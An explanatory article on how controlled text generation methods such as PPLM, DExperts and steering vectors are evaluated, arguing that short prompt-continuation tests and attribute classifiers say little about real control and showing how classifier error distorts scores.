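# Testing controlled text generation: why short prompt continuations say little about control, and how to test it better

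## How controlled generation works and how it is usually scored

Controlled text generation means making a language model produce text with a chosen property, called an attribute, such as a favourable opinion, a given topic or the absence of insults. A controller is whatever someone adds to the model to produce the attribute: a written instruction, further training, a change to word probabilities, or a change to the numbers inside the network while it runs.

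Interest in controllers grew after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs, but users could influence its tone and subject only through the prompt. Keskar, McCann and colleagues noted in *CTRL* (2019) that such prompts give no more than "a rough guide or starting point". Many controllers followed, and their inventors mostly tested them by giving the model a few opening words, letting it write a sentence or so, and having an automatic classifier check for the attribute. The meaning of the resulting score depends on how the model writes and what the controller changes.

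### Writing one token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. From the tokens so far it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. The program then draws one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

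p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The bar means "given". The prompt is the text that someone supplies at the start, and the continuation is what the model adds.

Because of the random draw, one prompt has many possible continuations. After "Q: What is the capital of Australia?", a good model gives Canberra the highest probability but also gives some to Melbourne and Sydney. Programs usually exclude the least likely tokens before drawing. Nucleus sampling, for instance, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.9. The draw from that set is still random, so a controller usually makes an attribute more frequent rather than certain, and any score for the attribute estimates how often it appears.

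*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) defines controlled generation as writing a continuation that flows naturally from the prompt and has the desired attribute. A controller can easily meet one of these requirements by sacrificing the other.

### PPLM: pushing the activations

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, left GPT-2's trained weights alone and altered its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads. Their method, PPLM, starts from Bayes' rule:

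p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The language model supplies p(x), the probability of the text x, and a small attribute classifier supplies p(a | x), the probability that the text has attribute a. For topics, the classifier is only a word list, and its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to the listed words as the next token. The list for "space" has 18 entries, including "planet", "galaxy" and "orbit". For sentiment, the classifier is a single trained layer that takes GPT-2's internal representation of the text as input. Dathathri and colleagues trained that layer on labelled sentences from film reviews.

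The work happens anew at every token. GPT-2 stores numbers for the tokens it has already processed and draws on them for each new prediction; call this store H. PPLM runs the model forward and lets the classifier score the result. It then computes the gradient g of log p(a | x) with respect to H, which is the direction in which a small change to H raises the classifier's score fastest, and moves H that way:

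ΔH ← ΔH + s · g / ‖g‖^γ

The step size s sets the control strength, and the denominator limits how large each step gets. After three to ten updates, the model recomputes its next-token probabilities from the altered store, and the program draws a token.

Dathathri and colleagues warn that with this push alone, the text soon drifts into unnatural strings that fool the classifier, so they add two restraints. The first is a penalty in the gradient step that grows as the altered predictions move away from the original ones. The second is to draw each token from a weighted geometric mean of the altered and original probabilities, with a weight of 0.8 to 0.95 on the altered ones.

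PPLM can then use the classifier again to choose among finished texts. In the main experiments, the program generated ten samples, discarded the repetitive ones, and kept those the classifier scored highest, three of the ten for topics and one of the ten for sentiment. A PPLM result can therefore combine two kinds of control, the push during writing and the selection afterwards. In the sentiment experiment, selection alone raised human-rated success about as much as the push did.

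### DExperts: adding and subtracting logits

Liu and colleagues leave the inside of the model untouched and correct its output. They fine-tune two further models, an expert on text that has the desired attribute and an anti-expert on text that has the undesired one. To reduce toxicity they used public comments that human raters had labelled, about 1.4 million non-toxic and 160,000 toxic. At each step all three models read the same text and produce logits: z from the base model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. The program draws the next token from

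softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where α is the control strength. Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", after which "her" opens the way to a violent scene. Suppose that only three words could follow and that α is 2, the value they used against toxicity. With invented logits the calculation runs as follows.

| Next word | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | z + 2(z⁺ − z⁻) | Probability without control | Probability with control |
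|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 63% | 10% |
| his | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 23% | 74% |
| the | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 14% | 16% |

The anti-expert's logit for "her" is one point higher than the expert's, so the word's logit falls by two points and it loses most of its probability. The logit for "his" rises by one point. The logit for "the" stays the same because the expert and anti-expert give it equal logits, and its probability rises slightly only because the three probabilities must sum to one. At α = 1, "her" would still have a probability of about 31 per cent, and at α = 0 the base model's probabilities would not change.

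The subtraction z⁺ − z⁻ largely cancels the preferences that the two specialists share. For example, both were trained on online comments, so both favour the vocabulary of online comments. To keep the text fluent, the program discards the base model's unlikely tokens before it adds the correction, so the specialists cannot bring them back. The same formula steers sentiment when one specialist is trained on favourable film reviews and the other on unfavourable ones.

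### Other ways to control a model

The oldest of the remaining methods trains the model to respond to control codes. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, on texts that each began with a code naming their source or kind. Given the prompt "A knife", CTRL writes a frightening scene after the code "Horror" and a customer review of a kitchen tool after the code "Reviews".

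*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses a smaller model of this type to predict the next token twice, once under the desired code and once under its opposite. For each candidate token, the program applies Bayes' rule to the two predictions to calculate the probability that the text, with that token added, belongs to the desired class. It then uses these probabilities to reweight the large model's predictions.

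Prompting means asking the model for the kind of text you want. For models that follow instructions, *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (2026) uses a template that begins "Write a fluent English text starting with" and then gives the opening words and the desired sentiment or topic.

In activation steering, the controller is a fixed vector added to the model's activations. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtract the second set of activations from the first. They multiply the difference by a chosen strength and add it at one layer while the model reads another prompt. Such vectors are appealing partly because they usually need less data than fine-tuning and take little computation to apply, according to *Understanding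 Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

### The short-continuation test

These controllers intervene in very different places, but one test can compare them all because it scores only the generated text. The version that PPLM made common has five steps.

1. Choose a small set of prompts. Dathathri and colleagues took 20 for topics, such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on", and 15 for sentiment, such as "The potato", "The lake" and "The year is 1910."
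2. Switch the controller on and sample one or more continuations for each pair of prompt and attribute, typically 20 to 100 tokens long.
3. Let a classifier label each text. Control success is the share of texts that receive the requested label.
4. Compute perplexity as a measure of fluency.
5. Compute distinct-n as a measure of diversity.

With the controller set to negative, one PPLM sample began "The potato is a pretty bad idea", which would count as a success. The classifier in step 3 is commonly a mid-sized language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, fine-tuned on labelled text. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists the usual training sets: tweets and film, product and restaurant reviews for sentiment; news and encyclopaedia entries for topic; and online comments for toxicity. Some tests add human raters, but the automatic score is the one available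 for every method.

Steps 4 and 5 exist because a controller can get a high classifier score with nonsense. When Dathathri and colleagues set the control strength for "science" to ten times its usual value, GPT-2 continued "The potato" by repeating "experiment", a word on the science list, until the sample ended.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it, for a text of t tokens, as

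PPL = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

The perplexity is 20 if the scoring model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, and 2 if it gives every token one in two. Lower perplexity counts as more fluent. The scoring model is normally not the one that wrote the text. Dathathri and colleagues used the original GPT, and Liu and colleagues used the largest GPT-2. Perplexities from different scoring models are not comparable. Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee good prose, because a repeated phrase soon becomes easy to predict.

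Distinct-n measures repetition by dividing the number of different n-word sequences in the output by the total number of words. "The lake is cold and the town is cold too" has ten words, of which seven are different, and eight different pairs of neighbouring words, so distinct-1 is 0.7 and distinct-2 is 0.8. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced the measure in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* for chatbots that answered almost everything with "I don't know".

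A distinct-n score depends on how much text is counted, because common words recur as a text grows. Dathathri and colleagues pooled all samples for an attribute and noted that CTRL scored higher partly because it had fewer samples. Liu and colleagues counted within the 25 continuations of each prompt. The same distinct-2 score of 0.8 may therefore reflect quite different degrees of repetition in two papers.

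### RealToxicityPrompts

A much larger version of the test exists for toxicity. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them with Perspective API. This online service estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a comment is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale and cut every sentence in half. The first halves became 100,000 prompts, averaging just under 12 tokens. Perspective scores about 22,000 of the prompts as toxic and nearly all the others as non-toxic.

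For each prompt the model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores every one. Gehman and colleagues summarise the results in two figures:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

GPT-2 without a controller scored 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic prompts, and 0.51 and 0.48 on non-toxic ones. Both scores describe the worst of 25 continuations, so the 0.48 means that about half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one continuation that reached 0.5, not that half of all continuations did. If every continuation had the same independent chance q of reaching 0.5, the chance of at least one in 25 doing so would be 1 − (1 − q)²⁵, and a q of only 2.6 per cent would give 0.48. Real prompts differ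 in risk, which pushes the true average above 2.6 per cent, but it could still be far below half.

The number of attempts also affects comparisons. With the same q of 2.6 per cent, ten attempts would give 0.23 instead of 0.48. Gehman and colleagues drew only ten continuations per prompt for PPLM, and used a tenth of the prompts, because each PPLM sample took 14 seconds, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2. Their toxicity probability of 0.17 for PPLM on non-toxic prompts therefore overstates its advantage by an unknown amount. Liu and colleagues later tested PPLM on a larger GPT-2 with a retrained classifier and found hardly any effect, with a toxicity probability of 0.518 against 0.520 without PPLM.

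DExperts did far better in that test, which used only non-toxic prompts. It cut the toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128 and the average maximum toxicity from 0.527 to 0.314. Perplexity rose from 25 to 32, and distinct-2 fell only from 0.85 to 0.84. Under the recipe, this large fall in the attribute score with modest losses in fluency and diversity counts as success.

### Why the recipe took this form, and how long it has lasted

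GPT-2 and its contemporaries were base models, which continue a text but do not reliably carry out requests, so a few opening words were the natural way to prompt them. Gehman and colleagues also wanted their test to resemble a real product, autocomplete, in which a system finishes a half-written sentence.

Slow generation encouraged short outputs. Krause and colleagues timed PPLM on the largest GPT-2 at 3.1 seconds per token, against 0.06 for the model alone. At that rate, a 20-token continuation takes about a minute and a 1,000-token essay takes 52. Human labelling is even more demanding. Dathathri and colleagues collected 7,560 human annotations for only 20 prompts to compare four variants of PPLM on seven topics. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions* (2024) scores by machine for this reason, and calls its automatic evaluation "free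 and fast". That is fair compared with human annotation, but automatic scoring can still take days. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication of DExperts, puts the free rate of Perspective API at one query per second. Scoring 25 continuations for each of 10,000 prompts would therefore take nearly three days, though nobody would have to read them.

Finally, fixed prompts let researchers compare a new method's results with older ones, which has kept the set-up in use. In *FreeCtrl*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed a controller that adjusts the weights of selected vectors inside the network. They said they followed earlier set-ups closely to make the comparison fair, and they reused PPLM's 35 prompts from 2019 on a mid-sized GPT-2. They generated five completions per prompt for each of seven attributes (two sentiments, four topics and detoxification),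 which made 1,225 sentences, or 175 per attribute. FreeCtrl reached 97.7 per cent on sentiment and 96.5 per cent on topic, compared with 80.0 and 70.6 for PPLM.

Some papers published in 2026 still use evaluation methods that began with older models. *A Comparative Study* placed PPLM's prompts inside instructions to newer models. *The Illusion of Control* based its main results on classifier accuracy, perplexity and distinct-n, and included GPT-2 among the models it tested. *Detoxification for LLM* reported the two RealToxicityPrompts scores for recent models without instruction training. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* describes its target as "pretrained completion models", although most people now use language models as assistants that take requests and answer at length.

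## What a claim of control says

Feng and colleagues measured their 97.7 per cent on sentiment using short completions of 35 prompts. Someone who wants to use a controller in a product needs to know whether it will do what they ask with their own prompts, at the length they need. People use "control" for at least three different claims, and the weakest is by far the easiest to support.

### Three claims

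Let p(x, a, n, s) be the probability that a text of n tokens really has attribute a when it is written after prompt x with the controller set to a at strength s. Let p₀(x, a, n) be the same probability without the controller.

- *Average shift:* for a given a, n and s, the mean of p over some set of prompts is higher than the mean of p₀.
- *Control on request:* for a given n and s, p is at least 1 − ε for every attribute on offer and nearly every prompt, including prompts that lean towards the opposite attribute. Here ε is the failure rate that the user will tolerate, say 0.05.
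- *Control in use:* p is at least 1 − ε for every attribute on offer and for nearly all the prompts, lengths and strengths that occur in real use, and the text stays as useful in other respects as it would have been without the controller.

A method can produce an average shift but fail badly at control on request, because a mean can rise even if many prompts get worse. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measures how far a steering vector moves a model's logits towards the answer that shows the desired behaviour. The mean rose for every type of prompt used to build the vectors, yet 29 to 43 per cent of the samples moved the opposite way. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) calls such inputs anti-steerable and reports that they make up almost half the inputs in many of the datasets with highly variable effects.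 A shift in the wrong direction may not change the model's answer, since the leading option may stay ahead. Even so, such a vector gives a user little assurance about any single prompt. The later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, therefore reports the size of the effect and the share of inputs pushed the wrong way separately.

Control can fail in other ways in practice. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), for instance, distinguishes miscalibration, where the requested property changes by the wrong amount, from side effects on other properties.

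### Reachable and controllable

Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines and processes, has exact terms for some of these distinctions. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, applied them to dialogue with generative models. A dialogue begins from an initial state x₀, which is some opening text. The user sends a request u₀, the model answers, and a function h turns the answer into a measurement y, such as a formality score. If y misses the target, the user sends feedback and the model tries again, for up to t turns. With U for the permitted inputs, the reachable set is

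R(x₀, U, t) = { y : some inputs u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ from U lead to yₜ = y }

Reachability is a weak property because it requires only one successful input, and nobody has to know in advance which one. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used a search program to find short prompts that would make a model produce a particular next token after a passage from Wikipedia. In at least 97 per cent of cases, they found a prompt of at most ten tokens that produced the token that actually came next. Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. So a suitable prompt usually exists, but a user would still have to find it.

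A system is controllable on a set of values Y′ if, for some number of turns t, R(x₀, U, t) = Y′ for every initial state x₀. Since hardly any system meets this definition, Cheng and colleagues also define an α-controllable set, which contains the values reachable from at least a share 1 − α of initial states. In their example, the initial states are an empty start, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey", and the user asks for sentences of one to ten words. If lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from exactly three of the four starts, and every other length from fewer, those lengths form the α-controllable set for α = 0.25.

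This is a much stronger claim than an average shift, because it covers all the targets and nearly all the starting points. It still does not mean that the model produces what the user requests. A model that returns an odd number whenever the user asks for an even one, and an even number whenever the user asks for an odd one, gets every request wrong. It is still fully controllable, because both kinds of number are reachable from every start. Cheng and colleagues therefore separately measure calibration, the agreement between requested and measured values.

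### How sampling gives a guarantee

Nobody can try every input from every opening, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the controllable set from samples. They first divide the scale into N bins. For formality, which runs from 0 to 1, ten bins of width 0.1 are enough. From one initial state they run m dialogues with randomly chosen requests and note which bins the answers fall into. If each dialogue has at least probability p of landing in a certain bin, the chance that all m miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing at least one of N such bins is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below δ, they need

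m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

With ten bins and p = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 104 dialogues. In a check on one model, about 40 were enough.

The procedure is repeated from k initial states, and only the bins reached from every one of them are kept. If more than a tenth of initial states cannot reach a bin, the chance of keeping it is below 0.9^k. The formality experiment used k = 61, which makes that bound about 0.0016, and m = 204 dialogues per initial state, for a total of 12,444. The overall confidence level is 95 per cent.

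The guarantee limits only the risk of declaring a value controllable when it isn't. The test can still reject a controllable value. Cheng and colleagues write that this error cannot occur, but that is true only of values reachable from every initial state. A value reachable from 95 per cent of initial states meets the 90 per cent standard, yet the chance that it is reachable from all 61 sampled states is 0.95⁶¹, or about 4 per cent. High coverage is therefore good evidence of controllability in this sense, but low coverage may result from a few difficult initial states.

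### What the experiments found

Cheng and colleagues tested three small instruction-trained models with three to four billion parameters. They used conversation openings written by another model, and unrelated to the task, as initial states. The tasks were to write a "story" with a stated percentage of formality, a string of one to ten characters, a sentence with a stated average word length, or an even or odd number.

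The table shows coverage, the share of possible values that fall in the estimated controllable set, after five turns with five worked examples in the first request. In each cell, the first figure is for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and the second is for random draws.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 1 | 0.57 / 0.68 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
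| String length, 1 to 10 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 | 0.18 / 0.51 | 0.07 / 0.09 | 0.61 / 0.64 |
| Even or odd number | 0.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 1.00 |

Cheng and colleagues call controllability "surprisingly fragile", and success on one task was a poor predictor of success on another. Qwen3-4B covered the whole formality scale but only 7 per cent of the word-length scale, where it tended to write stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". Without the worked examples, none of the three models covered the whole formality scale within five turns. Coverage rose with size among Qwen models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so much larger models may well do better. But without examples, even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

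The even-or-odd task shows most clearly that high average accuracy does not guarantee controllability. Under greedy decoding, SmolLM3-3B had high average accuracy but zero coverage. The experiment had 122 dialogues, two from each of 61 openings, and two wrong answers could produce this result. If one opening led only to odd numbers and another only to even ones, 120 of the 122 answers could be right, yet neither kind of number would be reachable from every opening. Such a model would still suit a user who can accept failure on one opening in thirty.

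With random draws, the same model's coverage was 1.00. Randomness can enlarge a reachable set without making a model better at following requests, because an odd number counts as reached even if the user asked for an even one. Cheng and colleagues report that outputs matched the requests less well under random draws.

Full coverage on formality also shows only a narrow kind of control. Qwen3-4B mostly picked the example closest to the requested score and changed a few words. One example of 25 per cent formality was "Wow I'm so tired", and when the user asked for 25.65 per cent, the model began with "wow i'm so tired of this weather". The answers were typically a single sentence, and the program capped them at 100 tokens. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not extend to other inputs, initial states or measuring functions. Their definition therefore makes explicit which prompts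 and targets a claim covers, but the experimenter still chooses the judge and the length of text.

### Three controllers that would pass

An invented controller shows how much a short-continuation test can miss. Suppose it adds "I love it" to the end of every text. After "The lake", the model might write "is cold and full of weeds. I love it." A sentiment classifier would probably accept many such texts, and average shift holds at least weakly, since the added words are favourable. If a second setting added "I hate it", the controller could score well on both targets, and it would count as controllable with the same classifier as the measuring function. But control on request fails when a person judges the texts, because adding "I love it" to a complaint doesn't make the text favourable.

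Distinct-n would hint at a repeated ending. If 25 continuations of 20 words all ended in the same three words, 48 word pairs would be repeats, and distinct-2 would fall by almost 0.1. A controller that rotated among 25 different compliments would avoid even that drop.

Another controller writes one pleasant clause, such as "is lovely", and ends the text. It could do this by resampling until the classifier labels the text pleasant, which is itself an alternative to control. The judge's label is correct, and the claim of average shift is true. Control on request may also be true for very short texts, if the controller can produce an unpleasant clause just as reliably. Control in use is false for anyone who wants a paragraph about the lake. RealToxicityPrompts sets a maximum of 20 tokens, so a controller meant to reduce toxicity could score well by stopping after four harmless words.

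The hardest case is a controller that works for 20 tokens and then switches off. In a 20-token test, it produces every text with the same probability as a controller that keeps working, so no number of samples can distinguish the two. Average shift holds, and control on request may also hold at that length. Control in use fails unless the model continues in the same way after the controller switches off, which is possible because the text it is continuing now includes its own opening.

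Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, discusses this kind of ambiguity using a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue. Similarly, a high 20-token score fits both "makes texts favourable" and "makes the first 20 tokens favourable". Reynolds points out that more observations of the same narrow kind may not help distinguish such descriptions.

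### The argument in premises

The case against reading much into a high short-continuation score runs as follows.

1. A test supports a claim only so far as the test would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false.
2. Control on request and control in use can fail because the judge is wrong, the prompts lean the other way, the texts are longer, the answers have a different format, or the controller damages the text in other respects.
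3. A test with an automatic judge, a few short openings and continuations of 20 to 100 tokens would probably not show these failures.
4. If the controller had no average effect on the tested texts, its score would probably be no higher than the uncontrolled model's.
5. Therefore a high score, well above the uncontrolled model's, supports average shift but gives little support to control on request or control in use.

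Premise 1 is a version of the severity requirement that the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo defends. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) requires that the data agree with the hypothesis and that the hypothesis would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. In her example, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so the hypothesis that 90 per cent of swans are white looks excellent by comparison. But the one bird hardly tests the 90 per cent figure, because it does little to rule out 30 or 60 per cent. Similarly, comparing a controller with no controller can refute "no effect" without ruling out "works for 20 tokens".

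Some statisticians reject Mayo's requirement and hold that only the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis matters. The argument also holds on their view. The observed data are equally probable whether the controller stops working after 20 tokens or keeps working, so they don't support either hypothesis over the other.

The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3, which are empirical. Invented controllers prove that failures can go undetected, but not that real controllers have such failures. The anti-steerable inputs are evidence that real controllers have failures that an average hides. Evidence for the other kinds of failure has to come from experiments that change the judge, the length or the format and measure how the score changes.

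The conclusion also needs qualifying for scores near 100 per cent, because they leave little room for failure on the tested prompts. At 97.7 per cent, at most 23 per cent of the combinations of prompt and target can have failed more than one time in ten, since otherwise the average would be lower. Such a score is some evidence of control on request, but only for those prompts at that length, and only if the classifier is accurate.

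### The test as a cheap screen

Defenders of the short-continuation test can accept all this and still think the test worth running, because it takes little effort and a controller that cannot make one sentence favourable is unlikely to manage a page. They can use it as a screen, rejecting controllers that fail and testing the rest more thoroughly. This fits with Reynolds's point that the same benchmark result may strongly support a claim about further items of the same type but barely support one about open-ended work.

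Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 per cent of new controllers would work in real use, that 95 per cent of those pass a short-continuation test, and that 60 per cent of the others also pass. A pass then raises the probability that a controller works from 20 to 28 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 3 per cent, so the test is useful mainly for discarding controllers. If only 10 per cent of the controllers that would fail in use passed the test, a pass would raise the probability to 70 per cent. The value of a good score therefore depends on how often such controllers pass, which short-continuation tests alone cannot measure.

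The defence also assumes that working controllers pass the screen. This is plausible for toxicity, where a single insult is a failure at any length. It is less safe for sentiment, because a favourable review may begin with the product's faults, and a classifier given only the first 20 tokens would mark it negative. A screen with a high pass mark could then reject controllers that produce well-organised long texts and keep those that put all the praise in the first clause.

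If the test is a screen, a small difference between two high scores is no reason to prefer one controller to the other for real use, and a paper that reports only this test has not tested control in use. Adding more short prompts would make the scores more precise but would not change this. Testing control in use requires texts like those that users will ask for. In Reynolds's example, a law firm that samples its own research requests and checks the finished memos can justify using a system for that work without relying on the benchmark.

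## How well a classifier recognises the attribute

A control score counts the outputs that an attribute classifier labels as having the target attribute. If the target is praise and the classifier labels a complaint as praise, the complaint counts as a success, and drawing more samples will not correct the error. The score can therefore be no more reliable than the classifier's labels on the kind of text that controlled models write.

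### What the classifier learns

A classifier is trained to match the labels that people gave. It learns to use whatever separates those labels in its training texts, which may not be what people based them on. In online comments, for example, insults often come with the name of the group they attack, so the classifier can learn to treat the name itself as evidence of toxicity. Gehman and colleagues note that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in harmless sentences like "I'm a gay man".

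Shortcuts of this kind work well on new texts from the same source, which is one reason test results look so good. Perspective API was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and has an AUC of 0.97, meaning that a randomly drawn toxic comment scores higher than a randomly drawn non-toxic one 97% of the time. Continuations of a prompt such as "The lake" are a different kind of text. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that scoring a language model's output uses Perspective outside its training domain and its intended purpose. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) describes Perspective's accuracy on another toxicity dataset as random.

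Gehman and colleagues ran a small check in which three of them judged 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2. Their judgements matched Perspective's on 88 per cent of the web documents and 80 per cent of the GPT-2 texts, and correlated with its scores at 0.83 and 0.65 respectively. With samples this small, an eight-point gap in agreement would occur by chance about one time in eight. The drop in correlation is much less likely to be due to chance, but it may reflect the length of the texts rather than machine authorship. GPT-2 normally wrote at most 20 tokens in these experiments, which gives a reader and a classifier less evidence than a web document does.

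Very short outputs also cause classification errors. Welbl and colleagues found that cutting text off after 20 tokens can split a word and leave only "ass", which the classifier scores as toxic. When they allowed up to 100 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences, their unmodified model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.37, even though longer texts have more room for toxic content.

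For sentiment and topic, *CTRLEval* (Ke, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence of a gap between a classifier's test accuracy and its usefulness. The study collected 360 sentiment-controlled and 960 topic-controlled texts from four controllers, including CTRL, PPLM and GeDi, and five people rated from 1 to 5 how well each text matched the request. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews was right on 94 per cent of its own test set, but its scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.22. A topic classifier trained on news was right on 92 per cent of its test set, and its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.36.

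A correlation of 0.22 can't be converted into an accuracy. Classifier scores tend to bunch near 0 and 1 while averaged ratings spread out, and if most of the texts had the requested sentiment, there was little variation to predict. Disagreement among human raters also limits how high the correlation can be. But the metric that *CTRLEval* proposes, which needs no labelled training data, reached 0.29 for sentiment and 0.52 for topic on the same ratings. At least for topic, the trained classifier missed a good deal of the information in the ratings.

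### From error rates to scores

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors. Sensitivity, Se, is the share of texts with the attribute that it flags. Specificity, Sp, is the share of texts without the attribute that it leaves alone. If a true share p of the outputs has the attribute, the classifier reports

q = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. Take a toxicity classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, and suppose that a controller makes toxic text rarer and rarer. Out of 10,000 outputs, the classifier would flag these:

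| Truly toxic | Correct flags | False alarms | Observed rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 160 | 17.6% | 91% |
| 5% | 400 | 190 | 5.9% | 68% |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 2.8% | 29% |
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 2.0% | 0% |

Every row uses the same classifier. As toxic text becomes rarer, the classifier makes fewer correct flags, but it has slightly more harmless text to flag by mistake.

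Classifier error can make a controller's improvement look smaller than it is. Between the 20 per cent row and the 1 per cent row, true toxicity falls by a factor of twenty, but the observed rate falls by a factor of only about six. The error most affects comparisons between good controllers. Reducing true toxicity from 1 per cent to zero might matter a great deal to a user, but it lowers the observed rate by less than a percentage point.

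The observed rate also has a floor at 1 − Sp, here 2 per cent, because the classifier wrongly flags that share of harmless text. A controller can get below it only by changing the harmless text, for example by avoiding subjects that are often wrongly flagged. The controller with the lowest score may therefore be one that has stopped mentioning gay people, because such mentions can cause false alarms.

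For the same reason, the observed rate of control success cannot exceed Se if the classifier is better than guessing. FreeCtrl scored 97.7 per cent on sentiment, so, apart from sampling error, the classifier must recognise at least 97.7 per cent of the successes among the generated texts. If it does worse than that on real reviews, the generated texts must be easier to classify than reviews, perhaps because their sentiment is blunter.

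### Working back to the true rate

Anyone who knows Se and Sp can solve the equation for p:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. With the error rates above, an observed 2.78 per cent gives 0.0078 / 0.78, the correct 1 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that wrongly accepts 30 per cent of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good ones. This judge gives a model that is right half the time a score of 60 per cent and one that is right 90 per cent of the time a score of 84 per cent, so a real difference of 40 points shrinks to 24 in the raw scores.

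The formula is undefined if Se + Sp = 1, because the judge then flags texts with and without the attribute equally often and the denominator is zero. Close to that point, the estimate becomes very unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the estimate grows with 1/(Se + Sp − 1)² and that epidemiologists have long warned against using the formula indiscriminately.

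The correction can also fail with a good classifier, because Se and Sp are estimated from texts that people have labelled. If the classifier flagged two of 100 texts that people had labelled harmless, a 95 per cent interval for its false-alarm rate would run from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. For an observed toxicity rate of 2.78 per cent, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from minus 5.8 to 3.2 per cent. Negative rates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of film recommendations by language models, had three labelled examples from which to estimate specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, but this does not remove the uncertainty.

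If an automatic judge flags nothing, reweighting its flags cannot recover the defects it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the judge raised no flags, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

For controlled generation, the most serious problem is that the formula is valid only if the classifier has the same error rates on the new texts as on the labelled ones. Suppose that researchers measure a specificity of 0.98 on uncontrolled text, but the controller changes the style so that specificity drops to 0.95. If 1 per cent of the controlled texts are toxic, the classifier flags 5.75 per cent, and the formula corrects this to 4.8 per cent, almost five times the true rate. Researchers can address this by having people label some of each controller's own output, including texts that the classifier did not flag.

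### People and a classifier on PPLM's sentiment texts

Dathathri and colleagues had people and a classifier score the same systems for sentiment. The classifier was trained on a different set of film reviews from the one used to build PPLM. The table gives the percentage of texts with the requested sentiment.

| System | Human raters | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 19.3 | 52.2 |
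| GPT-2, best of several samples | 41.5 | 62.2 |
| PPLM's gradient push, one sample | 39.6 | 64.4 |
| Full PPLM, push and selection | 73.7 | 78.8 |
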